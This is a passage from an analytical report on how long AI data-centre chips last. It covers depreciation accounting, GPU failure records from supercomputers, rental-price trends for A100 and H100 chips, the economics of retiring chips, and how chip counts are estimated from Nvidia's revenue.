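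Even the 15% minimum tax on the largest companies' reported profits uses tax depreciation instead of the depreciation in their accounts. Changing a server's estimated life from six years to four would therefore leave the tax bill the same. Deducting a server's full cost immediately affects how much computing power companies can buy, because it leaves them more cash while their purchases are growing. If purchases fall, the new deductions shrink and the old machines have none left, so tax bills rise.

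### When a choice of life is informative

A lifetime estimate is most informative when it lowers reported profit and the company has no obvious reason to want that. Amazon's shorter estimate fits this description better than any other hyperscaler's, especially as Amazon keeps applying it to new equipment. Nebius's four-year estimate is also informative, because Nebius could probably have defended the six years that CoreWeave uses for similar chips and reported higher profits.

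A longer estimated life is much weaker evidence. A company might adopt one because its servers last longer, or because it wants higher profits and its auditor will accept the estimate. Meta's 2025 extension fits both explanations. An unchanged estimate is even harder to interpret.

Losses on equipment that a company retires early could reveal more than any of these choices, because they reflect what the company actually did with the equipment. Large losses on four-year-old AI servers at Microsoft or Alphabet would be good evidence that a six-year lifetime estimate was too long.

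### From a wrong lifetime to fewer chips

A company that discovers it has been depreciating its servers too slowly still has the same machines and the same cash. The discovery reduces future computing power only if it makes the company, its investors or its lenders less willing to spend.

The correction could be abrupt. Suppose a company depreciates a $600 server over six years, at $100 a year, and decides after two years that it will last only four in total. It must then charge the remaining $400 over two years, which doubles the yearly charge to $200. If it had assumed four years from the start, it would have charged $150 a year.

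A write-down could come even more suddenly. If the company expects to earn $420 from that server over the rest of its life, it doesn't have to write down the $400 book value, even if a buyer would pay only $250. If the forecast then falls to $380, the company has to write the server down to $250 and report a $150 loss. Since companies usually test whole groups of assets, write-downs are likely to come late, perhaps after demand has weakened. They may result from lower spending more often than they cause it.

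Investors' confidence matters more than it did when Burry made his accusation, because the largest hyperscalers now spend nearly all the cash they generate and some are raising outside money. A large write-down could make it more expensive for them to raise money by selling shares and bonds. Oracle is the most exposed because its credit rating is already close to junk and Burry's estimate of overstated profits was higher for Oracle than for Meta. Neoclouds could run into trouble sooner than the biggest companies, because lower chip values would reduce the collateral they can offer for new loans.

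A change in expected returns would have a larger effect on spending. If investors require a 10% return, a $600 million group of servers must earn about $138 million a year after running costs if it lasts six years, or about $189 million if it lasts four. The shorter life raises the required income by 37%, so some projects that looked profitable would no longer be worth starting. A company whose managers already plan on four years would have no reason to change its plans, whatever lifetime its accounts assume.

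Any cut would probably affect 2028 more than 2027, because the companies have already committed to much of their 2027 spending. They might run their old chips for longer, which would offset part of the loss.

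## How long AI chips last in service

Hyperscalers publish very little about how long their chips stay in use. The best public records come from supercomputer centres run by universities and governments, which often use the same Nvidia chips. Meta's descriptions of its training runs and cloud providers' withdrawal notices add some evidence from industry.

A chip can leave service because it breaks, because its maker stops supporting the software it needs, or because its owner wants its electricity and space for a newer chip, even though it still works. These can happen at very different ages, so anyone forecasting installed computing power needs to know which usually happens first.

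### Interruptions and failures

When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it logged 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. That rate works out to one interruption a year for every six chips. If a chip died in each interruption, few H100s would survive ten years.

But most interruptions to a training run don't destroy a chip. The chips in a large run exchange results after every step, so when one stops, the others have to wait. The operator then restarts the run from the last saved copy of the model. The cause may be a software bug, a bad cable or a memory error that a restart clears. Even a chip that caused the problem can often return to service.

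*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) compares errors with replacements on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. It covers 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, and counts errors serious enough to interrupt a job or take a machine out of use.

| Delta | A100 | H100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
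| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Errors per replacement | about 3,700 | about 900 |

Most of the errors (60% on the A100s and 95% on the H100s) came from the unit that manages access to memory. A faulty user program can trigger such errors. Even a hardware fault may do little lasting harm. In one case, an H100 memory error ended a user's job, but the machine was back in service two minutes later.

Interruptions reduce a cluster's useful work much more than they reduce its number of chips. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ohio cluster where Meta trained its Muse Wonder models. Training stopped about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, and Meta has since improved this to more than 54,000. The Llama 3 log gives about 51,000, so the rate per chip has barely changed, although the two counts may be based on different definitions of an interruption. Meta plans to expand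 Prometheus to about a million GPUs. At the improved rate, a single job using all of them would stop about every three minutes.

Meta reports that its Muse Wonder runs made useful progress more than 85% of the time in pre-training, the longest stage, and more than 90% in reinforcement learning. More than 11% of the accelerators in Meta's Prometheus cluster have failed or sit idle as spares, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), which cites The Register. If the same share of a pre-training run's chips is idle, the run could lose nearly a quarter of its rated capacity to idle chips and lost time combined.

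The number of spare GPUs a training run needs depends heavily on how fast it recovers from failures. Cui and colleagues simulated an 800-GPU training job and found that it needed 20% more GPUs if each recovery took 40 minutes, but only 5% more if each took 5 minutes.

### How many chips had to be replaced

Delta's four A100 replacements over about 1,100 chip-years amount to 0.4% a year, and the two H100 replacements over about 240 chip-years amount to 0.8%. With so few replacements, the 95% ranges are wide, at roughly 0.1–0.9% for the A100s and 0.1–3% for the H100s. The data therefore don't establish that H100s break more often, but they do rule out heavy losses in the first months of service for H100s and the first two and a half years for A100s.

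The two H100s had memory faults, while the four A100s would no longer start. Uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per chip on Delta's H100s, which have 96 GB of memory each, as on its A100s, which have 40 GB. Both models can replace up to 512 faulty rows of memory with spares, so the H100 has fewer spares per gigabyte. Eight row replacements failed on the H100s within five months, and none failed on the A100s in the whole study.

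A much larger record comes from Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,756 V100s, the generation before the A100. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) covers Summit's double-bit errors from January 2020 to May 2022. In a double-bit error, two bits flip in the same word of memory. The chip can detect the error but can't correct it, so the job always stops.

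Summit had 295 of these errors, on only 112 GPUs. Thirty-three GPUs had more than one, and Oak Ridge took 11 of those out of service. Half of the repeat errors came within 20 hours of the previous one, which suggests that a few weak chips caused many of the errors. The monthly number of errors stayed fairly steady over those two and a half years, so the memory showed no sign of wearing out.

Summit's count of 11 GPUs out of 27,756 includes only those with repeated double-bit errors, so it is a minimum. Delta's count of four out of 448 includes every GPU that the staff replaced. Summit's far smaller share therefore doesn't show that V100s are more reliable than A100s.

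Chips may fail more often as they get older. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s that ran continuously for a year. Eight of the chips (6.25%) had hardware failures, and the cluster recovered from another 50 incidents. Nvidia launched the V100 in 2017, so many of these chips were probably much older than those in the Delta study. The builders tested the chips before using them, which should have removed the worst, but they couldn't know how previous owners had treated them. Some of the difference from Delta may therefore come from rough handling or resale rather than age.

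Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, had the worst record. It ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 GPUs. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) reports that Titan went through three rounds of rework, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. Reliability depended strongly on how well each GPU shed heat.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the Titan supercomputer to estimate how fast the world's stock of computing power wears out. It reports that Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing, and converts this to a loss of 30% a year. At that rate, Titan's more than 100,000 GPU-years would have produced about 30,000 failures, or 1.6 for every GPU in the machine. If the 2.8-year average covers only GPUs that failed, it is too low, because it leaves out those still working when Titan closed. Titan also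 needed three rounds of rework, which makes it a poor guide to chips in general.

These rates lead to very different forecasts. If a chip's risk of failure stays the same each year:

share still working = e^(−yearly failure rate × years)

| Record | Yearly failure rate | Still working after six years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delta, A100 | 0.4% | 98% |
| Delta, H100 | 0.8% | 95% |
| Second-hand V100 | 6.25% | 69% |
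| Titan, as used in GATE | 30% | 17% |

Delta's figures are the best guide to the first few years, because its chips are the most recent and the study counted replacements directly. The figures are probably too optimistic for later years. If the annual failure rate were 0.8% for the first four years and 6.25% for the next two, about 85% of chips would still be working after six years.

The claim that AI chips last only one to three years has a much weaker basis. *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, a Tom's Hardware article, traces it to an unnamed Alphabet specialist quoted by an investor. Tom's Hardware could not verify the specialist's identity. The specialist reportedly said that a GPU used 60–70% of the time would usually survive one to two years, and three at most. Delta's A100s averaged 51% utilisation over almost two and a half years, and staff replaced fewer than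 1% of them. The specialist's estimate and Delta's replacement rate could both be typical only if the extra use were extraordinarily damaging.

### When owners retire working machines

Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, has used its chips more heavily than Delta has. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, report that its GPUs do intensive computing for five to six years, running 85–94% of the time. The computing centre then moves them to lighter work for several more years.

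The paper spreads the carbon emitted in making the machines over ten years, six of intensive use and four of lighter use. This is an accounting assumption for a group of H100s that the centre installed only in 2024. The figure of five to six years describes the centre's actual practice, so it must come from earlier chips. The paper doesn't report how many of those chips broke before then.

Other supercomputers have similar lifetimes. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) finds that they typically run for five to seven years before their owners upgrade, repurpose or retire them. They stay on the list of the world's 500 fastest for only 1.4 years on average, so most of them do most of their work after leaving the list.

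Summit was the world's fastest supercomputer when it came online in 2018. Oak Ridge planned to retire it in November 2024, after giving it an extra year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*. By then, the laboratory had kept it running for about three years alongside its faster successor, Frontier. The memory study gives no reason to think that Summit's chips were wearing out.

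Public centres are an imperfect guide to how long companies keep their chips. They replace machines when governments pay for new ones, which may keep old chips running longer than a business would choose. But they don't earn rent from their chips, so they lose less by shutting down a machine that still works.

### When software support ends

Programs use a chip through software called a driver, and once the chip's maker stops updating the driver, newer AI software may not run on the chip. In June 2022 Nvidia announced that it would end support for the K80, which it had launched in 2014. Google Cloud withdrew the K80 on 1 May 2024, and customers could no longer use even their existing K80 machines from that day.

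Google Cloud stopped renting out the P100, launched in 2016, after 15 September 2026, according to its *NVIDIA P100 end of support*. Both models could therefore be rented until about ten years after launch. These dates give each model's age at withdrawal but not the age of a typical chip, because Google may have bought many of its chips well after launch and may have removed others before the withdrawal date.

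Cloud providers have to keep software secure and up to date for thousands of customers, so the end of support also affects them more than some other owners. A company that uses its own chips for one stable job, such as processing videos, could keep an old version of the software for longer. Even for cloud providers, though, ten years is well beyond the longest life any hyperscaler assumes in its accounts.

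### Reconstructing Meta's fleet

There is no equivalent record from a hyperscaler. In November 2026, Rajgopal tried to estimate one by reconstructing Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data. He chose Meta because it has said more than its rivals about how many chips it has and because it doesn't rent computing power to outsiders, which makes its figures easier to interpret. He put his assumptions in a spreadsheet so that others could check them.

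A reconstruction of this kind rests on a simple sum over every year in which the company bought chips:

chips in service = sum of (chips bought each year × share of them still in use)

Fast growth makes retirements hard to detect. At the recent growth rate, chips more than four years old would be only about 8% of the fleet of a company that keeps its chips for six years. An outsider who overestimated the company's purchases by about that much could wrongly conclude that it retires chips after four years.

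Knowing the age of the fleet also wouldn't fully settle the accounting dispute. Rajgopal argues that a company hasn't necessarily depreciated its old chips correctly just because they still work. He separates a chip's value in use, the cash it helps the company earn, from its replacement value, what the same amount of computing would cost today. The replacement value can fall quickly while the chip keeps running.

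Rajgopal wants Meta to publish a table of its fleet. To show how long chips last, the table would need to give how many chips Meta bought each year, how many of those are still running, and why it removed the rest. Readers could then tell whether the equipment Meta took off its books in 2025, on which it had charged about $4.3 billion of depreciation, had broken or was removed to make room for newer machines.

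### Hotter racks and bigger orders

Most of these records come from chips that used less power and sat in less crowded racks than the ones hyperscalers are buying now. Meta's Prometheus uses liquid-cooled systems that each link 72 GPUs to work as one accelerator. A fault in one GPU or its connections can disrupt the other 71, so more computing power may be lost during repairs.

Ostrouchov and colleagues found that heat mattered a great deal on Titan, but Oles and colleagues found no significant link between higher temperatures and double-bit errors on Summit. Summit had water cooling, which may have kept most of its GPUs below the temperatures that cause damage. If so, liquid cooling should help with the newest racks too.

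Power may be a bigger concern. On Summit, double-bit errors were more common when a GPU's power use swung sharply towards its limit, and on GPUs that had worked harder over their lives. Large training runs create both conditions, because thousands of chips compute at full power, pause to exchange results and then start again together. Delta's failure rates come from chips with average utilisation of about half or less, so they may be too low for chips that spend years training frontier models.

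Newer designs have also fixed some old weaknesses. Delta's A100s had 3,857 errors in a helper processor that takes work off the driver, and 1,922 in the links between GPUs. Its H100s had three helper-processor errors and no link errors. The H100s ran for much less time, but even per chip-year, helper-processor errors fell by more than 99%. Cui and colleagues attribute the improvement to better drivers and to a design that combines the GPU and CPU in one module.

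Buying chips in large numbers creates a different risk, because a design fault like Titan's could affect hundreds of thousands of identical chips at once. By comparison, if 0.8% of a million chips fail each year, the owner has to replace 8,000, which is routine for a company of Meta's size. Nvidia might pay to repair a design fault, but the owner would still lose the computing power until the repairs were done. Average failure rates from a few reliable machines are almost no help in estimating how likely such a fault is.

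### What usually comes first

Hyperscalers will probably remove most AI chips to make room for newer ones before the chips fail or lose software support. At Delta's failure rates, at least 95% of chips would still work after six years, and most would still work even if failure rates rose much higher as the chips aged. Software support for the K80 and P100 lasted about ten years. The supercomputers that closed after five to seven years did so before most of their chips had failed or software support had ended.

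The argument for replacing a working chip is strongest when power is scarce. In a blog post on GPU lifespans, Goedecke notes that a B100 reportedly uses twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work. A data centre that can't get more electricity could replace its A100s with half as many B100s and do 2.5 times as much work. He similarly thinks Oak Ridge could have kept Titan running but shut it down because the money and maintenance were better spent on Summit. Titan's history of faulty GPUs must have made that choice easier, though, so it isn't a clean example of replacing working chips.

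Meta's Ohio site is a more recent case of a company converting existing space for AI. Two years ago it was an ordinary data centre handling web traffic, according to Lee and colleagues, and Meta has since rebuilt it for training. They don't say what happened to the old servers. Replacing one generation of AI chips with the next can be hard because the new racks may need more power and liquid cooling than the building has. An owner may then leave the old chips in place and put the new ones in a new building.

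Some chips could still fail physically before their owners retire them, especially if they train large models at full power for years or if the chip design has a serious fault. No public record yet follows a large fleet of H100s past its fourth year, so a rise in failures at five or six years would be surprising but not shocking. For forecasts up to 2028, assuming that about 1% of chips break each year is much better supported than GATE's 30%. Most of the uncertainty is about when owners will switch off chips that still work, which depends on how much revenue the chips can generate for the power they use.

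## What rental and resale prices say about ageing chips

Most AI chips will probably still work when their owners retire them, so their useful life depends on how long someone will pay enough to use them. Rental prices are the best public evidence of this, especially for Nvidia's A100, announced in 2020, and H100, announced in 2022.

### Measuring depreciation from prices

Economists infer economic depreciation from what buyers pay for assets of different ages, a method that Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff established in 1981. For example, if a new server sells for $600 and an otherwise identical one-year-old server sells for $480 on the same day, servers lose 20% of their value in the first year. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies the method to AI models rather than chips, and notes that the resulting rate combines physical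 wear with obsolescence.

Used prices alone make assets seem to last too long, because only the survivors come up for sale. Hulten and Wykoff corrected for this by multiplying each price by the estimated share of units still in service at that age:

average value per unit bought = price of a used unit × share of units still in service

Suppose three-year-old servers sell for $300, half the price of new ones, but owners have already scrapped 10% of them. If the scrapped servers are worth nothing, the average value is $270 and the true depreciation is 55%, not 50%. This correction is small so far for AI chips, because fewer than 1% a year broke in the best recent records. It will grow if owners start scrapping chips that still work.

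Estimates of depreciation should compare the prices of chips of different ages on the same day. A single chip's price changes over time both because the chip gets older and because the whole market tightens or loosens. A shortage can hide depreciation completely, and a glut can exaggerate it. Most published figures follow one chip through time, so they mix the two effects.

The available prices are mostly rents, since there is no good public series of resale prices. Rents are a reasonable substitute if a chip's rent after running costs falls by the same percentage every year, because its value then falls at that rate too.

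### The fall in H100 rents and the recovery

Customers can rent GPUs on demand at an advertised price, at a spot price that moves with supply, or under a fixed-term contract. Contracts of six months or more make up most of the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers that tracks one-year H100 contracts. The firm considers advertised on-demand prices a poor guide because providers leave them unchanged for long periods while occupancy rises and falls. It also publishes an hourly index that combines spot and contract prices, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

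*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) collects rental prices going back to 2020. *AI Chip Lifespans*, a sceptical article from Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, quotes prices from the data company Silicon Data close to the market's low point. The latest figures come from two 2026 EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*. The B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

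| Date | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Type of price | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | A100 | $4.10 | Amazon's launch price | Zeoli |
| Summer 2023 | H100 | over $8 | Market rent | Zeoli |
| Mid-2024 | H100 | $4.77 | Spot composite | Zeoli |
| Early 2025 | H100 | $3.60 | Spot composite | Zeoli |
| October 2025 | H100 | $1.70 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| 17 December 2025 | H100 | $2.10 | Silicon Data rental rate | Princeton CITP |
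| 17 December 2025 | A100 | $1.35 | Silicon Data rental rate | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | H100 | $2.35 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| September 2026 | A100 | $1.02–1.58 | Market range | Zeoli |
| 14 September 2026 | H100 | $2.75 | Spot index | Zeoli |
| 16 October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | Completed neocloud rentals | EconoTimes |
| 12–18 October 2026 | H100 | $3.53 | Median advertised on-demand rate | EconoTimes |
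| 28 November 2026 | B200 | $9.52 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |
| 28 November 2026 | B300 | $10.85 | Implied rental price | EconoTimes |

The two October figures for the H100 differ by 29%, although they describe the same week. The gap is about as large as the whole price rise Epoch AI reported for the first months of 2026, so anyone who switches between series could mistake it for a recovery or overlook a real one. The one-year contract index avoids this problem, and it rose 38% in the five months to March.

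Demand for AI chips grew faster than supply, although before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were probably the main cause, while SemiAnalysis points to AI agents, coding tools, and image and video generation. Supply also tightened, as memory prices headed for four to five times their level of a year before, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

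Rents have held up since then. The index of completed rentals rose 4.6% in the 30 days to 16 October, and H100 prices rose again in the last week of November. But an H100 in October still earned about a third of what it did in the summer of 2023.

### Three years or six

National accountants have a rule for converting yearly depreciation into a service life. In the United States they treat software that lasts three years as losing 55% of its value a year, and software that lasts five years as losing 33%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Life multiplied by rate is 1.65 in both cases, a ratio that goes back to Hulten and Wykoff's estimates for equipment. So:

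equivalent life = 1.65 ÷ yearly rate of decline

The table applies this rule to different stretches of the rental record.

| Chip | Start | End | Yearly fall in rent | Equivalent life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | Summer 2023, $8 | October 2025, $1.70 | 50% | 3.3 years |
| H100 | Summer 2023, $8 | December 2025, $2.10 | 42% | 3.9 years |
| H100 | Summer 2023, $8 | October 2026, $2.74 | 28% | 5.9 years |
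| H100 | Mid-2024, $4.77 | October 2026, $2.74 | 21% | 7.7 years |
| A100 | 2020, $4.10 | September 2026, $1.02–1.58 | 15–21% | 8–11 years |

Price data ending at the low in October 2025 imply a life of about three years for the H100. Adding another year of data, with the same starting price, raises the estimate to six years. Starting after the 2023 shortage adds almost two more. Some of the differences arise because the rows mix types of price, and the A100's starting point is a list price that many customers probably didn't pay. The estimates are also somewhat too long because they leave out running costs, which take a growing share of the rent as it falls.

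Comparing A100 and H100 rents on the same day removes much of the effect of market-wide price changes. In December 2025 the A100, which is about two years older, rented for 64% of the H100's price. This implies that a chip's rent falls by roughly 21% a year and that its life is eight years. By September 2026 the A100's rent was 37–57% of the H100's, which implies a fall of 25–41% a year and a life of four to seven years. The shortage had apparently raised the H100's rent more than the A100's.

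The pace of improvement in new chips gives another check on how long old ones stay useful. Epoch AI finds that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that alone set rents, a chip would lose 23% of its value a year, which corresponds to a useful life of about seven years. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* notes that Microsoft's cloud retired several older Nvidia models about seven to nine years after their launch. Ornn sells price data on computing power and has an interest in the market for it, but those dates are public.

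Overall, prices since 2020 fit a six-year chip life better than a three-year one. But those years included two severe shortages, and no one has yet seen what old chips earn when new ones are plentiful and the fleet is as large as it is now.

### Brightman's case for three years

In April 2026, Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, estimated the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. That is at the top of the range Burry used to estimate how much profits were overstated. Brightman's main evidence, according to Tully (2026) in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race*, is that an H100 made $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%, but lost more than $4,400 in its fourth.

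The first figure is plausible for a chip bought early. A profit of $36,000 over a full year works out to $4.11 an hour, so the rent must have been higher, as it was in 2023 and much of 2024. The fourth-year loss is much harder to reconcile with 2026 prices. At the March contract rate of $2.35 an hour, a chip in use 70% of the time brings in about $14,400 a year. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running it at $0.40 an hour, leaving about $12,000. Subtracting a sixth of an all-in purchase cost of $40,000 still leaves a profit of $5,300.

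That would become Brightman's loss only if running costs and the required return on capital totalled almost $2 per hour of use, five times Zeoli's running cost, or if the rent were about $0.77 an hour, less than half the lowest price in the H100 record.

Brightman's definition of obsolescence also lowers his estimate of a chip's life. He considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its operating costs, cost of capital and yearly depreciation. But the depreciation depends on the life he is trying to estimate. A $40,000 chip depreciates by $13,300 a year over three years, or $6,700 a year over six. The $12,000 it earned at March's rent is less than the first figure but well above the second, so the estimate tends to match whichever life he assumes.

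Judging from his percentages, he appears to have divided profit by about $26,000 in year two and $13,000 in year four, which would fit the remaining book value of a $33,000 chip depreciated over five years. If so, the fourth-year loss includes about $6,600 of depreciation, and the chip was still bringing in more cash than it cost to run, so its owner would have no reason to switch it off.

The definition is more useful to someone deciding whether to buy a chip, because a buyer does need revenue to cover the price. The buyer should still add up earnings over the chip's whole life, since a loss in year four doesn't cancel a large profit in year two.

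Brightman also argues that only about a third of hyperscalers' spending expands their capacity, and that the rest is maintenance. Assuming that equipment lasts three years can produce that split. At the 72% yearly growth in spending that Epoch AI measured, straight-line depreciation over three years equals about 64% of the current year's spending. But replacing everything bought three years ago at its original cost would take only about 20% of this year's budget, because spending was so much lower then. The replacement figure is the right one for forecasting computing power, and it is lower still because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar.

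### Money that arrives early

A short life matters less if the chip pays for itself quickly. Zeoli calculates the earnings of a $40,000 H100 bought in the second half of 2023 and rented out 70% of the time at the spot prices that followed. After running costs, it earned $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. It recovered its purchase price in about 17 months. He expects it to earn $12,000 in each of years four to six, bringing the six-year total to about $101,000.

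Carpinelli and colleagues find a payback of about one year for their $4.5 million rack of 72 GPUs. The rack costs $0.2 million a year to run, and cloud providers quote $6.6–10.1 million a year to rent an equivalent. If customers paid the quoted prices and the rack were never idle, payback would take five to eight months. At half the lowest quote and 70% use, it would take about two years.

The date of purchase makes an even larger difference. The same $40,000 H100 would take five years to pay back at October 2025's rent of $1.70, and 2.8 years at October 2026's rent of $2.74. Most chips in the 2028 fleet will be ones that companies bought in 2026 or later, at prices that reflect the current shortage. Whether they also pay back early depends on how long the shortage lasts.

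Early payback protects the owner from a loss but doesn't make the chip last longer. After three years, Zeoli's H100 had only 36% of its lifetime earnings left, but a six-year straight-line schedule would still value it at 50% of its cost.

This makes profits look higher while a fleet is growing, because young chips with high earnings outnumber old ones. Zeoli calculates that straight-line depreciation equals 29% of a fleet's net cash when the fleet grows by 75% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. A slowdown alone could therefore cut a company's margin on its GPUs by about ten percentage points. Its overall profit margin would fall by less, because GPUs are only part of its business.

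### What a used chip would sell for

Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) lists single H100 cards at $25,000–35,000 on 20 July 2026. These are asking prices for cards without servers, from a company that rents out GPUs, so they are weak evidence of what a used card would sell for.

Rents can be used to estimate roughly what an ageing chip is worth. A buyer who expects an H100 to earn $12,000 a year for three more years, and who wants a 10% return, could pay about $30,000 for the chip and its share of the server. If the rent instead falls by 28% a year, the average decline since 2023, the buyer could pay about $21,000. Both estimates assume that the chip is busy 70% of the time and has no resale value after three years.

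Such differences matter to lenders. Nvidia plans to use its chips to help finance the AI boom, but banks and investors seem to think the chips are worth less than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Zeoli reports that loans against GPUs generally require repayment over three to five years. Any careful lender wants its money back before the collateral loses its value, so these terms don't mean that lenders expect the chips to be worthless by then.

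A cluster is harder to value than its parts. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes a $5 billion loan to xAI that gives lenders the right to take over a cluster of 200,000 GPUs near Memphis and rent it to other companies. Their rental income would depend on how well the cluster was running and whether the engineers who understood it had stayed, neither of which lenders can observe from outside.

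### When to switch off a working chip

An owner with plenty of power and space should keep a chip running as long as its rent exceeds the cost of electricity, hosting and maintenance. For an A100, Zeoli estimates $0.05 an hour for power and $0.36 for hosting. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Zhuang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates $0.08 an hour for power and $0.06 for maintenance on the A800, a closely related chip. It also includes $0.64 for depreciation over three years, but that is irrelevant to this decision because the owner has already bought the chip. Using the higher power estimate, the three running costs total about $0.50 an hour.

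The A100's hourly rent of $1.02–1.58 is two to three times that. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that occupancy rose from 74% in March 2026 to 90% by September. Even at 74% occupancy, the chip would earn at least $0.75 for every hour it was available.

A low enough rent can make an old, slow chip the cheapest choice for work that isn't urgent. Ornn calculates that producing a million tokens (fragments of text) with gpt-oss-120b, an open model, costs $0.12 on an A100 and $0.27 on an H100 at September's rents. The two measurements come from different set-ups, though, and the A100 has no advantage on an older model, Llama-2-70B. CoreWeave has signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

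When power is scarce, the old chip also has to beat what a new one could earn with the same electricity. Princeton CITP made this argument in December 2025, when it described H100 rents as barely above running costs. The rents were in fact about five times Zeoli's estimate of those costs, but the argument about power doesn't depend on that. The comparison is:

earnings per kilowatt = (rent − running costs − purchase cost of a new chip) ÷ power used

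The table compares the A100 and H100 with the GB300, a recent Nvidia system that uses B300 chips. Its power figures are an assumed 1 kilowatt for an A100 and 1.4 for an H100, including each chip's share of server and cooling power, and 2.1 for a GB300, based on SemiAnalysis' figure of 24,000 GPUs for 50 megawatts. A GB300's purchase cost is $1.64 an hour if Carpinelli and colleagues' rack price is spread over six years with a 10% return.

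| Chip | Current rent | Hourly earnings per kilowatt at current rent | At a five-year contract rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | $1.30 | $0.90 | $0.64 |
| H100 | $2.74 | $1.67 | $0.88 |
| GB300, after purchase cost | $10.85 | $4.27 | $1.86 |

The last column matters more, because a new chip has to recover its cost over several years and today's rents may not last. It applies Ornn's estimates of how much cheaper five-year contracts are than one-month ones: 20% for the A100, 40% for the H100 and 46% for the B300. These are analysts' estimates, not quoted prices, and the current rents come from different data series. But the GB300 has a wide margin, since its five-year rate would have to fall from about $5.80 an hour to $3.80 before keeping the H100 was the better choice.

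So an owner who is short of power and can get GB300s should replace both older chips, even though those chips earn several times their running costs. Few owners seem to be doing this, which suggests that power isn't their only constraint. In early 2026 customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September, and many older buildings can't cool the new racks. An owner with a limited supply of new chips gains more by putting them in an empty building than by replacing machines that already earn money.

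A fixed lifetime is therefore a poor way to forecast retirements. While new chips are scarce, old ones stay in use, and installed computing capacity is higher than a three-year or even a six-year life would imply. If chip supply catches up with demand before electricity supply does, rents for old chips will fall just as replacements become available, and owners could retire several years' worth of purchases at once.

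## Estimating installed computing power from spending

Outsiders rarely know how many AI chips a company has bought, because its accounts don't give the number. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many the manufacturers have sold and then works out who bought them.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia's chips make up more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and the company reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. Epoch AI divides that revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia has said on earnings calls, and estimates an average price for each model:

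chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price

For example, Nvidia took in $102.3 billion from computing products in the year to January 2025. A few per cent of that was software and cloud services. If 80% of the rest came from the H100 and H200, together known as Hopper, those chips brought in about $80 billion. At an average price of $28,000, Nvidia would have sold about 2.8 million of them. Epoch AI's price range of $25,000–32,000 gives 2.5 to 3.2 million. Prices are the main weakness of the method, because Nvidia doesn't publish them and sells some chips inside complete servers.

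Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on Epoch AI's model when he said that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China by October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.5 million Blackwells. A Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, so if Huang's figures are exact, the model's total is too low by roughly 0.9 million H100e, or about 5% of all the AI chips sold by then.

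The Hopper estimate is partly fitted to Huang's statement, so the close match between them can't independently confirm the estimate. Epoch AI later found a bug that had made its code use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count further above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other manufacturers' chips. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's part of Broadcom's AI revenue and divides it by a price built up from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It relies mainly on one disclosure by Amazon for Trainium chips and on analysts for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Trainium. Most of its 90% ranges span about a factor of two. Independent errors in the estimates for different chips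 partly cancel in the total, but an error in the prices of all Nvidia's chips would not.

### Dividing the chips among owners

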